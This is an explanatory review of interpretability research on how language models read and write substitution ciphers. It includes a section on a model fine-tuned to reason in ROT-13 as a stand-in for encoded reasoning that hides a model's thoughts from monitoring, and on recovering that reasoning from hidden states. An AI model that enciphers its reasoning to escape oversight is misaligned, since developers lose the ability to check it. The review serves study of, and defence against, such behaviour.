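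These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. BERT saw no scrambled words, only a clean sentence with a gap and a short list of candidates, so its accuracy indicates how much the context could contribute. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much a model relies on it. Sperduti and Moreo's word counts suggest why context might matter so little. Only 1,372 of the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the corpus share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another word. A model that made full use of the letters could identify nearly all the others without context. A better test of whether models can fall back on context would use ambiguous words like "form" and "from", which are probably rare among Wang and colleagues' long target words.

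Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. One read normal text, one read words with the inner letters in alphabetical order, and one read words with all the letters in alphabetical order. After equal training, their average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694. With four times as much training, the model for sorted inner letters reached 0.709, almost matching the normal model, which had no extra training.

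The models trained on sorted text could not have been recovering ordinary spellings, because they had rarely encountered longer words spelled normally. The model trained on words with sorted inner letters always encountered "people" as "pelope", a token with its own embedding. It learned the meaning of "pelope" from the surrounding words, just as a normal model learns the meaning of "people".

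## Do models work out a new substitution cipher from examples?

Unlike scrambling, which keeps a word's letters, token substitution removes the original word completely. If "harbour" stands for "machine", a model can work that out only from how the text uses "harbour". In experiments, models do somewhat better on such text when each word always has the same substitute, so they evidently learn something from the consistency. The evidence that they internally turn "harbour" back into "machine" is much weaker, because simple repetition could explain the main hidden-state result.

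### Swapping words inside the prompt

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studied substitution with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each example pairs a text with an answer, such as a review with "positive" or "negative". The prompt contains no instructions, no mention of a cipher and no plaintext. A model could do well on ordinary examples by recognising a task it knows from training. But a random substitution is very unlikely to have occurred in training, so any benefit from applying it consistently should come from the prompt.

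The cipher is a function c that maps each entry in the vocabulary to itself or to another entry. The shuffle rate r is the share of entries that map to a different one. In the reversible version, c is a fixed one-to-one mapping. In one prompt with r = 0.6, "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" becomes "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". In a later review in the same prompt, "a major career" becomes "a Venezuela career".

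In the irreversible version, the program replaces the same words but picks a new random substitute each time. "Major" might become "Venezuela" in one review and "steak" in the next, so there is no key to learn. Both versions leave the same words readable. The comparison is needed because these readable words often give away the answer on their own.

Two further choices make the cipher easier to learn. Models handle common tokens better than rare ones, so Fang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped tokens only within a group. They also favoured examples that contained the substitutes in the test text, so a model interpreting "Venezuela" had usually seen it in an example.

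A transformer can, in principle, infer a key from a prompt. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes transformers trained on prompts that alternate ciphertext letters with their plaintext. These models learned to decipher new letter substitutions, including letters that had not yet appeared in the prompt. There are 26! (about 2⁸⁸) possible keys, too many for the models to have memorised. But the models were trained for exactly this task and were given plaintext beside the ciphertext, two advantages that the general-purpose models in *ICL CIPHERS* lacked.

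### How much a consistent key helps

Fang and colleagues used film reviews (SST-2), beauty product reviews (Amazon), a four-option sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and a two-option test of what a missing pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). The table gives percent accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt, first for the irreversible cipher and then for the reversible one.

| Task and shuffle rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
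|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 0.5 | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 0.6 | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 0.3 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 0.1 | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

The reversible cipher gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 settings. The exceptions were Gemma on HellaSwag and both OLMo and Gemma on WinoGrande. OLMo's accuracy on those two tests was close to chance, so its results there are weak evidence. On WinoGrande, only a tenth of the vocabulary had substitutes, which left little to decipher. Gemma's result on HellaSwag is harder to explain, since its accuracy was well above chance but no higher with the reversible cipher.

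On the Amazon reviews, Llama's advantage from the reversible cipher grew from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 with fifty. The advantage was largest at shuffle rates between 0.4 and 0.6, as one would expect, because lower rates leave little of the cipher to learn and higher rates leave too little readable text to learn it from.

A larger model did not benefit more. Across the six prompt lengths, the average advantage on Amazon was 7.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, according to the appendix of Fang and colleagues, 4.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. If this advantage measured skill at deciphering, we would expect it to be greater for the larger model. But the larger model did much better on the irreversible text, so it may have had less to gain from the ciphered words.

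The significance tests deserve some caution because Fang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000 for OLMo's 0.2-point gain on HellaSwag, which cannot be right for a comparison of accuracy. With at most 1,000 questions in each of three runs, 0.2 points is about six answers, and the p-value would be above 0.01 even if no other answer had changed. The test may have compared which options the model chose instead of how often it was right. The gains on reviews are more convincing because they are larger and appear in all four models.

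The irreversible text might also be harder because it contains more rare tokens, which would have nothing to do with the key. The published definition says its substitutes come from the whole set of ciphered tokens and doesn't mention frequency groups. If the program followed that definition literally, it would have replaced most common words with rare tokens, while the reversible cipher replaced them with other common words. But Fang and colleagues describe frequency matching as a general rule, so they may have applied it to both.

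### Learning the answers without the words

A model could use a substitute correctly without knowing which word it replaced. Suppose "today" stands for "love", and the prompt contains ten reviews with "today", eight of them positive. The model can learn that "today" signals a positive review and apply this to the test review. The irreversible cipher also removes this link, because it gives "love" a different substitute in each review, so no substitute appears often enough for the model to link it to positive reviews.

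Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model does not have to solve the cipher completely and may only need to capture an attribute of a word, such as its sentiment. But a model that learns only the sentiment of "today", the substitute for "love", has not recovered "love", and it would treat the substitutes for "perfect" and "recommend" in much the same way. The examples make this shortcut easier because they are deliberately chosen to include the test review's substitutes, together with answers.

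The shortcut fits the results on reviews, but it does not explain the largest gain in the table, Qwen's 9.5 points on HellaSwag. HellaSwag answers are option numbers, and no word reliably goes with a particular number. Repetition within a question may explain part of the gain. In one of the published prompts, a man sits at a piano, and "titled" replaces "piano" in the question and in two of the four options, including the correct one, "begins playing the titled". A model can narrow the choice by matching the repeated word, without working out what "titled" stands for. The irreversible cipher would remove this clue by replacing the three occurrences of "piano" with three unrelated words.

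A simple test of this explanation would keep the substitution consistent within each question but change the key from one question to the next. If Qwen's advantage remained, it could not have come from learning the cipher from the examples. Fang and colleagues do not report such a test.

The published Amazon prompt has a similar oddity: "in" becomes "regions" in the solved examples but "perimeter" in the test review, so the test review seems to use a different key. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because the other published prompts are consistent and Llama's growing advantage with more examples would be hard to explain if all the prompts had this fault.

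### The rank difference

For the hidden-state analysis, Fang and colleagues used a smaller cipher on the Amazon reviews. They took the 600 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives, chose 30 at random to replace, and chose another 30 as fixed substitutes. For each word they built a prompt from 15 reviews that contained it. In the irreversible version, they replaced each occurrence with a random word from the 570 outside the original 30.

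They then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, one position before each ciphered word, and ranked the vocabulary by its scores, with rank 1 as the best. The measure is

rank difference = rank(original) − rank(substitute)

A positive value means that the model prefers the substitute, which is easy to get backwards because a good rank is a small number. Suppose the text is "The washing harbour flooded the kitchen", where "harbour" stands for "machine", and the lens reads the state at "washing". With invented ranks, the results might be:

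| Occurrence of "harbour" | Rank of "machine" | Rank of "harbour" | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 8,000 | −7,997 |
| 5th | 10 | 400 | −390 |
| 15th | 60 | 5 | +55 |

At first the model expects "machine", as any English reader would. By the fifteenth occurrence it expects "harbour".

Fang and colleagues found this pattern in the deeper layers. The difference went from negative to positive as the model processed more substitutions with the reversible cipher, but showed no trend with the irreversible one. They take the first result to suggest that the model "starts to understand the cipher", and their abstract refers to evidence that language models can internally decode ciphered inputs. In the introduction, though, they call the trends "promising, albeit weak".

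They also tried several other readouts, including Patchscopes, but only the logit lens worked. They describe these attempts in a single sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether the model had not recovered the words or the methods were badly set up. But a positive result from one readout out of several is weaker evidence than it would be if that readout were the only one tried.

The size of the average difference can also depend mostly on words that the model considers very unlikely, because a move from rank 8,000 to rank 4,000 changes the difference by 4,000, while a move from rank 100 to rank 1 changes it by only 99. The sign is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the substitute rose or the original fell. A fall in the original's rank probably isn't the whole explanation, since the original words are equally absent from the irreversible text, where there was no trend.

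### Expecting "harbour" without reading it as "machine"

This readout, like any taken before the ciphered word, comes too early to test whether the model recovers the original word. A high rank for "harbour" at "washing" shows that the model predicts that token next, but not that it will decode the token as "machine".

A model can predict the substitute without recovering the original word, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a text replaces "machine" with "harbour". One model could predict "harbour" after "washing" because it has seen the pair before, but still represent "harbour" as a place for ships. Another could represent every "harbour" as "machine" but still rank "machine" first as the next word, because it has learned English much better than this author's habits. The first model would do better on the rank difference, although only the second has recovered the original word.

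An appendix to the study is even further from a test of internal decoding. In it, Fang and colleagues average the rank difference at the last layer over groups of three occurrences, and find that it rises with the reversible cipher on both SST-2 and Amazon. But applying the logit lens to the last layer returns the model's ordinary prediction, so the result confirms that the model learns to predict the substitutes, which a researcher could have seen from its output alone.

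### Copying as an explanation

Language models readily repeat words that have already appeared in a text, partly through attention heads called induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the token that followed it and raises that token's score. If a cipher replaces "machine" with "harbour", an induction head that has seen "washing harbour" once would favour "harbour" after the next "washing", without needing any information about machines.

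Induction heads can be responsible for most of what a model learns from a prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to predict artificial token sequences. Switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

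Fang and colleagues' irreversible comparison does not rule out copying, because it removes repetition as well as the key. In the reversible prompt, "harbour" appears in all 15 reviews that originally contained "machine". In the irreversible one, each of the 15 occurrences is replaced by a separate draw from 570 words, and there is a better than 80% chance that all the substitutes are different. A model could not predict the next substitute by copying or by deciphering, so we would expect no trend under either explanation.

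*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) shows that models can use a substitute word when told to. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was given instructions such as to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", and then completed sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Over 870 word pairs, the average probability of the substitute ("letter" in this example) rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the natural word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. The experiment also shows that exposure alone affects these scores.

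Without the instruction, a single sentence that used "letter" where "mouse" belonged had almost no such effect. The probability of "mouse" rose by about 5 points and that of "letter" hardly changed. One example is evidently not enough for this model to adopt a substitution, though 15 might be. Goworek and Dubossarsky also found that words became more likely after an instruction that did not fit the sentence to be completed. They attribute this to priming, in which a token seen earlier in the prompt becomes more likely later. To isolate the effect of an added sentence, they compare each prompt with one that has the same instruction but not the added sentence. The rank difference has no comparable correction.

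Llama probably does more than copy. It might also learn which kinds of sentence the substitute "harbour" appears in and predict it in a new sentence about appliances. That would be a step towards treating "harbour" like "machine". The rank difference can't distinguish this from copying, because both raise the score of "harbour" before it appears.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

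Most of the necessary tests require small changes to the existing design. The predictions below are for an idealised model that relies on only one mechanism.

| Test | If the model learns the key | If a shortcut is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number of times each substitute appears, but shuffle the substitutes among the ciphered positions | The rank difference stops rising | It still rises, because the same words keep recurring |
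| Rank the correct substitute only against the other 29 | It moves to the top where its original would fit | All 30 become more likely together |
| Choose examples so that each substitute appears equally often with each answer | The accuracy gap remains | The gap on reviews shrinks or disappears |
| Give examples about sentiment, then ask whether a "harbour" uses electricity | The answer fits a machine | The answer fits a port, or is a guess |

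Ranking the correct substitute against the other 29 may require only a different calculation on the same readouts, with no new model runs. The calculation should include only positions where the preceding word has not already been followed by that substitute. Otherwise, if "washing harbour" has already appeared, an induction head could pick out "harbour" at the next "washing".

Researchers could also switch off the copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have two sets of heads for repeating text. One set copies individual tokens, and the other copies whole words by their meaning and is responsible for tasks such as translating a word. With the token-copying heads switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. If the rank difference still rose in a cipher prompt with these heads off, token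 copying could not be the whole explanation. If the rise disappeared, the result would be less clear, because a model that does decipher the text may also need those heads to find earlier uses of "harbour".

None of these tests shows recovery directly. To show it, a researcher has to read the hidden state at "harbour" with a readout fixed on plaintext and check whether "machine" ranks above the other 29 original words. Even then, the surrounding text could produce a false positive, as *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* illustrates. The paper re-examines an earlier finding that models shown random walks on a graph, with a word at each node, come to arrange their hidden states like the graph. It proposes that this happens because attention to the previous token mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. One round of such mixing on random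 vectors was enough to reproduce the arrangement.

The same could happen with a cipher. The states at "harbour" in "washing harbour" and "machine" in "washing machine" both contain information about "washing", so they would become more alike even if the model had learned nothing about the substitution. Replacing "harbour" with an unrelated word, such as "temperature", would show how much of the similarity comes from the neighbouring words alone.

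Finally, a recovered word might not affect the model's answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models struggled to use new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their hidden states encoded those meanings. A cipher study would also need a swap like the one from "spider" to "ant" to test whether the recovered word affects the answer.

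### Translating a language without breaking its cipher

A model can improve at a task on ciphertext even if it can't decipher the text when asked. The clearest example is an experiment in *Rashid* with ten enciphered languages. In the enciphered French, "phrase" becomes "nyfélâ". GPT-5.1 had a dictionary, three sample translations and grammar notes to help it translate. Without this help, it produced fluent English that had nothing to do with the original. For example, when the French sentence was about a brother who had torn everything out, the model's translation was about a small, dark house.

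In the test that required the model to decipher first, it received 150 texts in five of the languages, with instructions that spelled out each step. The recovered text scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, about the level of random output. BLEU measures how many word sequences match the correct text.

The translations were better. On chrF, a similar scale that compares short sequences of letters, they averaged 36 when the model had to decipher the text first and 42 when it only had to translate with the same materials. Translations from the original languages scored 61, and translations from ciphered text without any help scored 26. The dictionary, samples and notes therefore added about 16 points, and trying to decipher the text first brought no further gain.

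The failure is more striking because the dictionary reveals parts of the key. Given an entry that defines "nyfélâ" as "sentence", a solver who suspects French could match it to "phrase" and recover six letters. GPT-5.1 often went wrong here by translating the dictionary's English meanings into the language it had guessed, instead of working on the ciphertext. The deciphered text was no better even for Polish, which it often identified correctly.

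*Rashid* concludes that the model did not decipher the text "under the hood" either. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not examine hidden states, and a model may represent something that it cannot write out on request. The result also applies only to GPT-5.1 with unfamiliar keys. A newer model that can search for a key in writing or with code might well break these ciphers, but that would not show what happens when it translates directly.

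The comparison with *ICL CIPHERS* is also limited because *Rashid* supplied word meanings, whereas the models in *ICL CIPHERS* had to infer everything from labelled texts. Even with those meanings, an automatic grader gave 88% of the translations the worst possible score, so the model had learned to pick up some of the content but not to read the language fluently.

In another of its experiments, GPT-5.1 answered multiple-choice questions in the ciphered languages either directly or after writing out an English translation, with the same materials available both times. It did better when it translated first. If the model had been fully converting the questions into familiar words inside its layers, writing out the translation should have made little difference.

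## Do plain words appear inside a model that is writing in cipher?

In the few cases researchers have examined, the plain English word usually appears in a model's hidden states shortly before the model writes it in cipher. This is good evidence that these models choose their words in something close to English and encipher them late. It is much weaker evidence about decoding, because writing "znpuvar" requires applying the key to "machine", while reading it requires undoing the key, and a model might be able to do only one of these.

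### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Developers can check the reasoning a model writes before its answer for signs of trouble, but not if that reasoning is in a code nobody can read. Ching Fang and Samuel Marks built a harmless version of such a model for *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, to test whether the reasoning could be recovered from its hidden states.

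Fang and Marks had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model with 80 layers, respond to prompts from real chatbot conversations. A program then converted the reasoning in each response to ROT-13 and left the final answer in English. The researchers trained the same model further on about 85,500 of these altered responses using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. They left the embedding table and output layer unchanged.

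The test consisted of 50 two-step questions. One asks for the capital of the state where America's first woman in space was born. To answer Sacramento, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Fang and Marks also converted its reasoning back to English and, allowing for misspellings, found the right person in 73.5% of the transcripts and the right state in 83.7%.

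The paper does not report how the model did on these questions before the extra training, so it is unclear whether the cipher reduced its accuracy. The answer key also contains mistakes. It gives New York as Elizabeth Blackwell's birthplace and Oregon as Ken Kesey's, but Blackwell was born in England and Kesey in Colorado. Neither problem affects the hidden-state results, which compare a readout with what the model wrote, whether or not it was true.

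### English near layer 58

For every word of the ciphered reasoning, Fang and Marks applied the logit lens while the model was writing the word and recorded the probability of its English translation. The average was highest in the intermediate to late layers, with a peak around layer 58. The difference between layers is easy to see in the lens's top guesses for one short passage, from a question about the US president in 1905:

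| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, converted from ROT-13 | I need to find out where Theodore Roosevelt was born |
| Lens at layer 40 | next need needs information know Ang pire Fountain ese birth where |
| Lens at layer 60 | need q find q out where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt TR was born |
| Lens at layer 58, confident guesses only | need find out where Roosevelt was born |

At layer 40, some relevant words appear among the noise. At layer 60, the passage is nearly readable, apart from a stray "q" after "need" and "find". In ROT-13 these words are "arrq" and "svaq", so the "q" probably comes from the ciphertext. The high-confidence predictions at layer 58 also begin with "nl", the last two letters of "Bxnl", which is "Okay" in ROT-13.

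The lens also returns many word endings, such as "ify" when the model is writing "identify" and "ifornia" when it is writing "California". The model apparently tracks how much of the English word it has already enciphered.

Fang and Marks also made a concept vector from the plain-text name of each person or state, with random words as the baseline. The model's hidden states resembled the vector for "Sally Ride" most closely where the ciphered reasoning was discussing her. The gap between these positions and a random control was largest around layer 20, much earlier than the lens's peak.

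The two peaks don't conflict, because the lens needs a state that already resembles the model's output, whereas a concept vector only has to match plain text at the same layer. The early peak might come from reading, since at layer 20 the model may still be processing the name it has just written. But the comparison can't separate reading from writing, because it uses states at the mention, where the model has read part of the name and is still writing the rest.

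### Turning lens output into a transcript

Reading the lens's guesses for a whole page of reasoning is tiring, so Fang and Marks automated it. Their program takes the lens's top token at every step and drops repeated words. The best version also drops tokens that score below a threshold. A small model, Llama-8B, receives the result as a "corrupted" transcript and rewrites it as a legible paragraph. Llama-70B then compares this paragraph with the true reasoning in English and grades the similarity from 0 to 10, where 10 means that every sentence has the same meaning.

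In the first of two baselines, the grader compared transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. This is a sensible minimum because all 50 questions have nearly the same form and their transcripts share phrases like "let me break this down". In the second, the grader received the raw ROT-13 text, in case it could read the cipher without help. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 barely improved scores over layer 58 alone, but removing uncertain tokens improved them significantly.

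Neither baseline measures how much the paraphrasing model contributes. That model has learned a good deal about famous Americans and could probably write most of a transcript from the words "Ride", "California" and "Sacramento" in any order. In the published Sally Ride example, its transcript gives her birth year as 1951, which is correct but appears in neither the original reasoning nor the lens output. The transcript also gives her birthplace as Sacramento, which is wrong and not stated in the original reasoning.

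A worse error occurs in a question about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's reasoning was about Hillary Clinton, but the lens returned "Cond" several times before it reached "Clinton". The paraphrase turned this into a passage about Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, neither of whom appears in the decrypted text. Perhaps the model's hidden states briefly represented Rice, who left the office in January 2009, and the lens detected this. It could also be an error of the lens. The paraphrase doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it reads equally smoothly where it is wrong.

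A fairer test would give the paraphrasing model the question alone, or the lens's words in random order, and score the resulting paragraphs. The evidence for English in the hidden states doesn't depend on the paraphrasing model, because the word-by-word lens results come before any paraphrasing.

The method is also slightly less unsupervised than its name suggests, because Fang and Marks knew that layer 58 was a good choice from comparing the lens's output with the true English. Someone facing an unknown cipher would have to choose a layer by how readable its output looks. That would probably work when the differences are as large as those between layers 40 and 60.

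### Did the training keep the English inside?

The result is solid for this model. The lens can't have learned ROT-13, because the extra training did not change the output layer. Guessing from context is also less of a problem here than it is for a model that reads cipher. When a model writes, its guess at the next word is the word it is choosing, which is what the experiment is meant to detect.

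Whether it applies to others is more doubtful, because the model was trained on enciphered copies of its own English reasoning. It could already produce this reasoning and only had to learn the conversion. The easiest solution was probably to leave the English reasoning as it was and add a step near the end that swaps the letters. Light training with small added matrices makes a deeper reorganisation even less likely. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their method may have favoured a solution that preserves most of the original model's representations.

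They expect that a model that developed a code without such training would do so through reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own solutions and is rewarded for good results. It might then invent shorthand that has no word-for-word English equivalent. ROT-13 is unusually convenient because it preserves word order, spaces, punctuation and digits, and each ciphered word stands for one English word, so the lens output lines up with the text. If one symbol stood for a whole step of an argument, the lens would have no single English token to find.

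### "Water" on its way to "w4t3r"

*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open-weight models that had no special training in writing cipher. The tests used ten ciphers and 15 common words, including "machine" and "water". In one task, the prompt gave the word and the model had to put it into cipher. In the other, the prompt gave only a definition, so the model had to find the word first. Each prompt included two or three solved examples and told the model to output only the answer. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30.

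| Cipher | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak (digits for similar-looking letters) | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Rail fence | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Caesar, shift of 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| ROT-13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Vigenère | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5, tested for comparison, got at least 29 out of 30 on every cipher. Its weights are not public, so the logit lens results cover only the three weaker models.

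In the main example, Llama has to write "water" in Leetspeak as "w4t3r". The lens shows "water" at around layers 22 to 24 of 32. At layer 28 the word begins to break up into "wat" and "wa", and the last two layers produce the "w". For the next token, the lens output changes from "ate" to "4". Qwen shows a similar pattern even later in the network, with the English word at layer 32 and the ciphered characters at layers 35 and 36, the last two.

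This example illustrates late enciphering well, but the word "water" was in the prompt, so the middle layers may just have been copying it. Leetspeak also leaves three of the five letters unchanged. The definition task is a better test because the prompt never states the word. On that task, Gemma had the English word at layer 33 and enciphered it into Leetspeak at layer 40. However, Gross and colleagues describe the task in their methods as answering a definition in cipher, but in their results as turning a ciphered word back into English. The Gemma example fits the description in the methods, since the model ends by enciphering.

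Gemma's Base64 answers don't follow the pattern. The lens shows the first two characters of the code without ever showing the English word or a piece of it. Gemma may have memorised the Base64 forms of common words. For example, "water" becomes "d2F0ZXI=", and a model that has seen this pairing often enough can produce "d2" without working through the word's letters. Attention could also have fetched the information from the plain word's position in the prompt, so the absence of English at the last position doesn't mean that the model didn't use the word.

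Gross and colleagues applied the lens only to prompts that the model had answered correctly, which for Llama were 20 of 300. They can't tell, then, whether an English word in the middle layers distinguishes success from failure. If "water" also appears when the answer is wrong, the model must be failing at the enciphering. Gross and colleagues report that many of Llama's and Gemma's wrong answers were off by only one or two characters, which suggests this is the case. Running the lens on those near misses would take little extra work and would show whether the English word appears there too.

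In the reverse direction, from cipher to English, the lens showed the whole English word as one token, with no letter-by-letter stage. But the English word was also the answer, so the lens may only have shown the model's output a few layers early.

### Steering towards a cipher

If a model represents "write in ROT-13" as a direction in its hidden states, adding that direction to them should make it write in ROT-13 without being asked. Gross and colleagues computed a steering vector, v, for this direction in much the same way as a concept vector, using ROT-13 texts as the examples and the same texts in English as the baseline.

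They added v to the hidden states in layers 7 to 14 while the models answered ordinary questions. Gemma and Qwen hardly responded until the strength was about 20 times normal, and then produced mostly random text. Llama 3.1 8B responded at normal strength, but many of its answers were in natural languages, including Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek. At a slightly higher strength, Lithuanian, Yiddish and Croatian also appeared.

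Gross and colleagues suggest that the model represents ciphers and rarer languages in similar ways. They averaged the model's hidden states for 45 prompts in each of 16 languages and ten ciphers. The ciphers formed a cluster, and some rarely written languages, such as Inupiaq and Kalaallisut, were closer to it than German or French.

A simpler explanation is that the vector mostly points away from English. Suppose the first number in a toy hidden state measures how English a text is and the second measures how much it is like ROT-13. If English text averages (10, 0) and ROT-13 text averages (1, 2), then v is (−9, 2). Adding v removes a lot of English and adds only a little ROT-13. Llama got none of its 30 ROT-13 prompts right, so when pushed away from English it would naturally switch to something else it can write.

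Two other results fit this explanation. When Gross and colleagues built vectors from shifts of 7 and 21, a smaller Llama model often responded in ROT-13 or the ordinary Caesar cipher, so the vectors evidently did not specify the shift. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found that a vector pointing from Latin script to the scripts of Hindi and Arabic sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai. They concluded that the vector encoded a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin scripts.

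A good control would be a vector built from random letters and English. If it also produced Welsh and Swahili, the effect would not depend on ciphers. The language labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o assigned them and had to judge some text that was only nominally in a particular language.

### What happens with ordinary languages

Both Gross et al. and Fang and Marks compare their lens results to findings on foreign languages, where there is far more evidence. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky et al. (2024) gave Llama-2 models tasks in which English was neither the source nor the target language, such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the logit lens still gave "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word, which became more probable only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter model, English dominated from about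 layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. Fang and Marks's peak at layer 58, in a newer Llama model with the same number of layers, is in the middle of this range.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that models also pass through English when they write whole sentences in other languages. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words. For Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose developers had trained it on 23 languages.

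In Llama and Aya, articles and prepositions seldom took this route. The lens transcripts of the ROT-13 model similarly contain almost no "the" or "of". Perhaps the model writes the ciphered forms "gur" and "bs" directly, because they are so frequent that it has learned them as words in their own right.

Wendler and colleagues describe the middle layers as a space of concepts that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones, because the model saw much more English in training. They don't think the model literally translates into English first, since most of each middle-layer state lay in directions that have little effect on the lens's output. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) goes further, using experiments that move hidden states between translation prompts to argue that the model has concepts that belong to no particular language.

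The logit lens may exaggerate how much English is in the hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several readouts to the same hidden states. The plain logit lens assigned much more probability to English than did the tuned lens or a method that finds the language whose typical states are closest to a given hidden state. For a cipher, such a bias could explain why the lens returns English instead of ciphertext, but not why it returns "Roosevelt" just where the model is writing "Ebbfriryg".

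Replacing hidden states gives more direct evidence than reading them. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one language pair and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the good run's prompt into the bad run, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 15 or 16 could switch the output to English if the good run was translating into English, whether the copied state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. From layer 17 on, a state from the same sentence worked better than one from an unrelated sentence.

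The preference for English appeared one layer before any trace of the particular sentence. In a four-option reading test, copying the state from a correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying a state from another question left accuracy at about chance. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order, though less sharply in Llama. When the target language was closely related, such as Norwegian instead of Swedish, the choice of language appeared much later, at around layer 24 in Gemma.

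The same experiment would work well on the ROT-13 model. Schut and colleagues propose that a hidden state is roughly the sum of a part for the content and a part for the language. The cipher version would be

h(writing "znpuvar") ≈ h(machine) + h(ROT-13)

If this holds, a researcher could take the state of a model about to write "rabbit" in plain English, copy only its content part into the ciphering run, and get "enoovg" as output. That would show that the model uses the English-like state to produce the ciphertext. Neither of the two cipher studies ran this test.

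### Changing the alphabet

Transliteration, which rewrites a word in another alphabet, is probably the closest natural parallel to a letter cipher. Gurgurov and colleagues had Llama-2-13B transliterate the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced roughly "kaduva", into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the middle-to-upper layers, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters, and the Devanagari appeared only afterwards. The intermediate form was therefore the Malayalam word in the alphabet the model handles best, not the English word "tiger". In Llama 3.1 8B, they found similar Latin fragments with all five target scripts they tried.

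They also looked for the components that determine the script. For Hindi, they copied the activity of five attention heads, most of them in late layers, from a run in Devanagari to a run in Latin letters. This switched the output to Devanagari in 36% of cases when they copied the activity for the first token only, and in all cases when they kept copying it for later tokens. They found no similarly small set of components for the opposite switch. If a model enciphers its text in a separate late step, a few heads might be responsible for that too, and researchers could look for them the same way.

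Some evidence also suggests that reasoning models settle on an output language in their late layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to the first token of the written reasoning. Two of its models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, had similar logit-lens curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. The paper describes the lens as suggestive rather than causal.

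### Planning a word and reading it back

Suppose a model is reasoning in ROT-13 about household appliances and is about to write "znpuvar". At the position before "zn", its state may well represent "machine", because its own reasoning has led it to that word before there is any ciphertext for the word to decode. A model can also plan a word several words ahead. Schut and colleagues saw "growing" in the lens several tokens before Llama wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". In the rhyming experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

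Once the model has written "zn" and "pu", the state at "pu" contains both the plan to finish the word and the four cipher letters already written. Fang and Marks average over all the positions in a word, so their result mixes planning with reading.

The model has to use words it wrote earlier in cipher, such as "Fnyyl Evqr" when it reasons from Sally Ride to California. It could decode the letters, or it could use attention to look up its hidden states from when it was planning the name, which contain the English form. Attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced, so a name that becomes readable English at layer 58 is available to later positions only from layer 59 on. Earlier layers would have to use the ciphertext or some less English-like form of the name.

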